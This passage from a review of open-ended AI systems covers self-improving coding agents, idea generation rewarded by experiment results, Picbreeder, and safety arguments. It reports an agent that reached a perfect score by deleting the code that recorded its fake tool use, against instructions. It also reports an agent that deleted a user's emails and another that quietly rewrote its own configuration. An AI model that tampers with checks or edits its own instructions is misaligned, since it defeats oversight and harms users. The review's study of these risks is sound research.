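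After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 per cent. A version of the search that kept only the latest working agent did worse. The best agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the problems in a different benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. At least some of the improvement was therefore not specific to SWE-bench.

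One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates $13,000 for a run with newer models. Later systems score higher, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one at 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench problems. That system used a different language model, so its higher score doesn't show how much the search method improved.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model made up tool results instead of using the tool. Their code recorded special markers whenever the agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that the tool use was fake. One agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Choosing by score alone would have meant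 releasing the second agent. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that such hacking was more frequent when the code was visible.

### Rewarding ideas for their results

Research ideas can also be judged by their results if a computer can carry them out. Si and colleagues found that experts' excitement about model-written ideas faded after the ideas were executed, and proposed using the results as a reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) then built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score.

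They used it to improve a small model's mathematics and to train another small model faster. An evolutionary search tried both combinations of ideas that had worked and completely new ideas, gradually shifting towards the combinations. Within ten rounds, it raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the best result by students on a Stanford course (68.8 per cent). It also cut the other model's training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

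Training the idea generator itself was less successful. The reward was the experiment's score, or zero if the code failed. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the other problem, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

A reward for real results can still discourage discovery. Suppose a bold idea would reach 60 per cent accuracy but has only a 30 per cent chance of running. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. A safe idea that would reach 48 per cent and has a 90 per cent chance of running averages 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43. Training favours the safe idea, although a researcher who needs only one breakthrough would prefer to try the bold one several times. The researchers briefly tried penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gain and stopped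 early.

The tests also required a lot of computing power. Each round on the second problem used 1,024 graphics processors at once. If every experiment had run for its full 25 minutes, 68 rounds would have taken about 29,000 processor-hours. The results came from small models, and nobody checked whether the ideas would help larger ones. During development, some ideas also gained an unfair advantage by letting the model see the words it was supposed to predict, until the researchers changed the evaluation.

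*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a narrower reward, based on whether an idea improved an existing solution when another agent implemented it. Si and colleagues had also suggested training a model to predict results from past experiments. That would take much less compute than implementing each idea, but the reward would again be a prediction that the generator could learn to exploit.

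### Useless-looking stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, have long objected to steering a search by results, because the steps that lead to an important discovery often look nothing like it and may seem useless when they first appear. A search that keeps only what brings it closer to a target will discard those steps. Sheth and colleagues cite Stanley and Lehman's work for the view that some problems cannot be solved by following a specified objective.

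Two of the systems above provide some support for the objection. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. In MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four good networks and found that it often passed through distant parts of the grid. AlphaEvolve's limits also fit the objection. Georgiev and colleagues found it excellent at results already within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

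Other evidence suggests that targets can help. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had to make a set of points as small as possible, starting from q² points. Without hints, it reduced the set by roughly q log q points. When the researchers told it that a reduction of about q^1.5 was possible, it soon began to find such sets. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this increases the reduction from about 94,000 points to about a million.

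Some problems may also not need an elaborate search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking a model for many independent attempts can often match evolutionary search while processing far less text. In those cases, finding the answer did not depend on a chain of stepping stones. Si, Yang and colleagues found that evolutionary search clearly beat independent attempts, but they compared equal numbers of ideas, and the evolutionary search used much longer prompts.

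The objection also doesn't help much in choosing what to keep. Most things that look useless are useless, and nobody has the resources to develop them all. As a compromise, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept every agent that worked but put more effort into developing those that scored well.

### Two decisions, two scores

A developer can go further and use interest to choose what the system explores, but worth to choose what it releases or learns from. An odd program that fails the main test can then stay in the archive as a possible stepping stone without reaching users or becoming a training example. OMNI partly worked this way, since its judge chose tasks but gave no reward.

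Suppose a system generates 10,000 ideas, of which 1 per cent work, and its developer can test only 100. Testing 100 at random would turn up one working idea on average. If ideas that look interesting are three times as likely to work as the average idea, testing 100 of those would turn up three. An interest score can therefore be useful even if 97 per cent of the ideas it selects fail, provided that they are then tested.

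If the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of the 97 bad ideas, about five of the eight ideas that pass will be bad. A second test with independent errors would cut those five to about 0.2 on average. A program that had learned to game the first test would pass it again, so the second test should measure something different, as the second coding benchmark did for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

If the system tests only interesting ideas, no one learns which dull ones would have worked. Using some of the tests on randomly chosen ideas would reveal this, but more of the tests would fail.

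### Where no cheap test exists

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that systems like AlphaEvolve can only do science in domains that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and computer code. Even in these domains, the evaluator may test only part of what matters. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve finds examples that pass a finite set of checks, and that mathematicians must still design scores that reflect the problem and prove the general result.

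Other work has no quick test. A theory of history cannot be checked by running it, as code can, and a companion chatbot's effect on a user's life may take months to appear. A minimal criterion can still remove nonsense, and a grid can keep the outputs varied, but neither can separate valuable outputs from those that are only appealing.

Some researchers are trying to improve the evaluators along with the systems they judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this for scientific papers, evolving a writer, a reviewer and an adversarial reviewer in a single run. But a reviewer can become stricter or harder to fool without becoming better at recognising important work. Checking whether it has become better requires an independent way to tell which papers are important, which researchers lacked to begin with.

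## Human selection and oversight of open-ended systems

Where no easy test exists, people can select the outputs themselves. On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and published roughly 10,000 of them. Picbreeder is the best evidence that people can guide an open-ended search well by choosing what interests them.

### Breeding pictures

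A small neural network drew each picture, computing the colour of every pixel from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The program then made random changes to copies of the parents' networks, mixing them if there were several, and showed the visitor the results. Some changes added neurons or connections, so the networks could become more complex over many generations. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that this made pictures multiply to an extent not seen in any similar system at the time.

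Most networks of this type draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found skulls, butterflies, apples and cars, often without looking for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding from a picture that resembled an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like a car's wheels. This gave him the idea for novelty search.

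Finding such pictures on purpose can be harder. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an experiment in which a computer ran the same evolutionary algorithm with the skull and the butterfly as targets and rediscovered neither. But ordinary neural-network training, which adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its errors, can copy the skull almost perfectly.

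In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made such a copy to see whether the two networks also worked the same way internally. They kept the layout of the network that visitors had bred, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to reproduce the colour of each pixel. They then drew the activity of every neuron as a picture.

In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and later layers built on it. Separate neurons handled the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appeared only in the final layer. When the researchers changed one weight at a time, some changes to the bred network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while changes to the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues compare the copy to messy software that does the same job separately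 in several places. They suspect that large AI models have a similar problem, which could make it harder for them to generalise and to learn new things.

Networks that each draw one picture are very different from large AI models, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain. The two networks they compare also differ in several ways. The bred network grew from a smaller one, had no fixed target, and depended on people's choices, whereas the copy started at full size and had a target from the beginning. Any of these differences could explain the bred network's tidier structure, so the result does not show that human interest produced it. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the lack of a fixed target, and expect that evolution towards a single target would often produce the same messy structure as the copy's.

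### What kept Picbreeder harmless

Picbreeder arguably met all four conditions for drifting towards exploiting engagement. People's choices drove the search, they saw its results, those results could affect their later choices, and nothing else checked whether the pictures were worthwhile. Yet it is known for producing pictures of things like skulls and butterflies rather than for compulsive use.

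One likely reason is that a picture's value lies mostly in how it looks, so visitors' interest was a good measure of it. A visitor could also take in the whole picture at once, whereas nobody can see at a glance whether a theorem is true or whether a companion chatbot will be good for them in six months. And a bad picture wasted only a few seconds of the visitor's time.

The optimisation was also weak. The program made random changes and never learned what visitors liked. Visitors compared only 15 pictures at a time, and an average session lasted just over 20 generations. A reward model trained on every visitor's choices could have steered each new batch towards pictures that kept visitors clicking.

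Picbreeder visitors' tastes differed too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) mentions a prolific user who concentrated on simple shapes and straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces. Their choices were not fully independent, because the home page promoted the pictures with the best ratings and the most descendants. Gautheron and colleagues found that showing people each picture's popularity made later pictures less diverse. But Picbreeder's visitors could always ignore the popular pictures and start from scratch.

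### More than people can read

Picbreeder's visitors took about eight years to publish 10,000 pictures. The preprint server arXiv now receives about four times as many papers in a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools contributed to this growth by making some kinds of research faster and easier.

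The latest month's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. If moderators spent ten minutes on each paper, a month's submissions would take about 6,700 hours, or the full working time of 42 people. Judging the papers' quality would take far longer.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much volunteers can handle rather than how much science people are doing. That is a drawback, but removing the limit would not give anyone more time to read.

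Developers of open-ended systems face a similar choice. They can produce less, leave most of the output unexamined, or use an automatic judge to decide what people see, which is often the cheapest option. Suppose a system makes 10,000 outputs a day and its developers can read 50. If a judge picks the 50 and people choose the best five, the judge narrows the field by a factor of 200 and people narrow it by a factor of 10. People make the final decision, but they never see the other 9,950 outputs. Those will include many of the outputs people would have liked best if the judge agrees with them as poorly as models did about model-written mathematics problems.

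Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, make all the choices that visitors had made on the original site. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, and the model published one picture per session. It kept returning to the same pictures, producing dozens of trivial variations on the same fox-like or fishbone-like shape. When it could see its ten previous steps, it produced a huge number of near-identical drinks cans viewed from above.

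The researchers then gave the model up to 1,000 different personalities, such as one searching for the dry red of terracotta. The table compares the resulting collections on three measures, where higher scores are better.

| Who chose the pictures | Resemblance to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
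| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

By these measures, the model with 1,000 personalities almost matched people and slightly exceeded them on variety of content. But in runs with many personalities, 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures were noisy patterns with nothing recognisable in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions used to measure variety of content, so it could have raised the score by describing these patterns in many different ways. The researchers found the human collection more evocative and diverse, but they did not ask independent people to compare the collections. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

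### The case for putting safety first

Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers must address the risks of open-ended systems before anyone deploys them widely. They start from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which some later output is always harder to predict. A common measure of prediction error is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the observer gave the output, so outputs the observer thought less likely have larger errors. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can foresee everything such a system will make, including outputs that might be harmful.

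They define the risk of an output A, as judged at time t, as

R(A) = expected harm of A, given what the observer knows at time t

and call the output acceptably safe if R(A) is no higher than a chosen limit, ε.

The result about prediction applies only to observers for whom the system is open-ended, so the alien expert on flight might foresee every aircraft design. An observer who keeps watching also gets better at predicting any given output. And errors can rise forever without becoming large. If the error for output number T is 3 − 1/T bits, each output is harder to predict than the last, but the error never reaches 3 bits, which corresponds to giving the actual output a probability of one in eight.

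Sheth and colleagues list seven kinds of risk and suggest responses to them.

| Risk | Why it arises | Examples of proposed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Outputs move away from what people have seen | Monitor the system as it runs, and limit how much outputs change at each step |
| Loss of control | Guidance that suited early outputs may not suit later ones | Set some permanent rules, and keep exploration close to behaviour known to be safe |
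| Misalignment | There is no fixed goal to check, and the system's values may change | Keep updating its training in human values |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so runs are hard to repeat | Require the system to explain its decisions in readable form |
| Wasted resources | Useful results may come late or never | Adjust spending limits as the search proceeds |
| Harm to society | Outputs may mislead people, change their values or arrive faster than society can adapt | Require audits and consult the public |
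| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety compete | Decide explicitly which matters most in each use |

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are incomplete solutions, and they do not test them. Some would also rely on additional automatic judges, such as monitors that need little compute and could screen every output, passing suspicious ones to a person or a more capable model. The claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third seems too strong, since a faster and more accurate safety test could improve speed and safety without reducing novelty.

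The real-world examples come from agents that are not fully open-ended. When one agent running on the OpenClaw software condensed its memory, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. This was harmful, but forgetting an instruction has little to do with novelty. In a more relevant example, an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

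Critics might say that open-ended systems could learn to cooperate without outside control, or that they can make other AI systems safer by finding those systems' weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled tests may not last elsewhere, and that a useful testing tool can still be dangerous. They answer the objection that too much caution would slow valuable work by saying that they do not want to constrain development broadly. This position is easier to defend than their opening statement that the risks must be addressed "before further development".

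### Does unpredictable mean unsafe?

An unpredictable output can be harmless. AlphaGo's moves surprised expert players, but it could only place stones on a board. Expected harm cannot exceed the worst possible harm, so a developer who can keep the worst possible harm low does not need to predict each output.

Suppose one output in 10,000 would cause 1,000 units of harm and the rest none. The expected harm per output is 0.1, so the system is unsafe if the limit is 0.01. Restricting what outputs can do, so that the worst one causes only 50 units of harm, would reduce the expected harm to 0.005. The system would then be acceptable, though no more predictable.

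Such restrictions work best when an output has to act to cause harm. They work less well for a system that makes scientific discoveries, because a recipe for a dangerous virus can do harm once somebody reads it. Unpredictability is therefore a serious problem for systems with broad powers or dangerous subject matter, but not for open-ended systems in general.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests that a search may have broad, predictable regularities even if nobody can foresee its details. Biologists have similarly debated whether intelligence like ours would appear again if evolution started over, and the evidence so far is mixed. The rebuilt Picbreeder is a small example of such regularities. Nobody could have predicted each picture, but the drinks cans turned up in several separate runs with the same settings. Developers might be able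 to find a system's recurring problems in small runs before starting a large one.

Ecoffet and colleagues see a basic tension between control and creativity. They imagine a society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and say it might spread discoveries that make weapons more effective. If a central agency instead decided what scientists study and restricted what they share, the society might discover very little. They leave open how to get most of the benefits with the least risk.

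Ecoffet and colleagues also distinguish between the designer's goals, the behaviour the search rewards, and the goals the resulting agents develop. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control and care about justice. Ecoffet and colleagues regard much of what is good in human life as a result of this gap between what was rewarded and what people want, whereas Sheth and colleagues treat such gaps mainly as a danger. The human example shows that a gap can have good results, but it gives no reason to expect an AI's new goals to be good.

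Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic that safety and open-endedness can advance together. By their definition, a system is open-ended for people only while they can learn from its outputs, so developers who want a useful system have a reason to keep it understandable. But this argument rests partly on the definition. A system that people could no longer learn from could keep running, and could still be open-ended for another AI. People can also understand an output and still be harmed by it, as with clear instructions for making a poison.

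Hughes and colleagues also want safety methods that get stronger as new failures appear. This would help only with failures that people notice and can recover from. To help people notice them, they suggest that a system should alert its users to unexpected and possibly important outputs, though something would again have to judge which outputs are important.

### Checks for drift

People can still check a sample when they cannot read everything. For example, they can mix early and late outputs, hide the dates and show them to people who have never used the system. If regular users' ratings rose from 60 to 80 between the early and late outputs, but newcomers' ratings rose only from 60 to 62, most of the improvement would exist only for regular users. Developers would then need to find out whether the system had changed those users' tastes for better or worse.

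Researchers have tried parts of this check. In DarwinTunes, listeners compared clips from different generations, and Mishra and colleagues showed new participants model-written problems without saying where they came from. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) reports that people preferred images from a collaborative breeding experiment to random ones in 60 per cent of cases. An automatic aesthetic score followed a rather different trend from people's ratings over the generations, so it would have been a poor substitute for those ratings. Detecting a 60 per cent preference takes about 200 independent comparisons, however many outputs the system has made.

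Researchers could collect delayed ratings by asking people, some weeks after they saw an output, whether it had been worth their time. This could reveal outputs that aroused curiosity and then disappointed. The closest trials are Kirk and colleagues' month-long study of chatbot conversations and Si and colleagues' comparison of research ideas before and after they were carried out. Neither used delayed ratings to check an open-ended system for drift.

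Earle and colleagues audited an archive of pictures. They started with a random picture, then repeatedly added the one that differed most from those already chosen, until they had 100. Because this method tries to avoid near-duplicates, finding them among the 100 suggests that the archive lacks variety. The researchers also scored how evenly the pictures' family tree branched. The score was 0.24 when the model chose, 0.36 when people chose and 0.54 when choices were random, which showed that the model kept breeding from the same few pictures.

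Looking at the pictures also mattered, because the noisy patterns appeared in the collections that scored highest for variety. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each suspicious picture several times to see whether the descriptions agree, and asking people to judge the results, but they have not done either. An audit should also include a random sample, which gives a better idea of how common a fault is. If 1 per cent of outputs have a fault, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance.

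Developers can also compare early interest with later use. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) uses a measure of success for Picbreeder's pictures that reflects both whether users chose to breed from them and whether they found the descendants worth publishing. The paper studied how the pictures evolved, but similar records could reveal drift in the ratings. If highly rated pictures once had many published descendants and newer ones with the same ratings have few, the ratings have become a worse predictor of later use. Picbreeder's home page complicates this comparison because it promoted highly rated pictures, which also made people more likely to breed from them. A developer could make the comparison fairer by leaving a random share of outputs out of the promoted lists.
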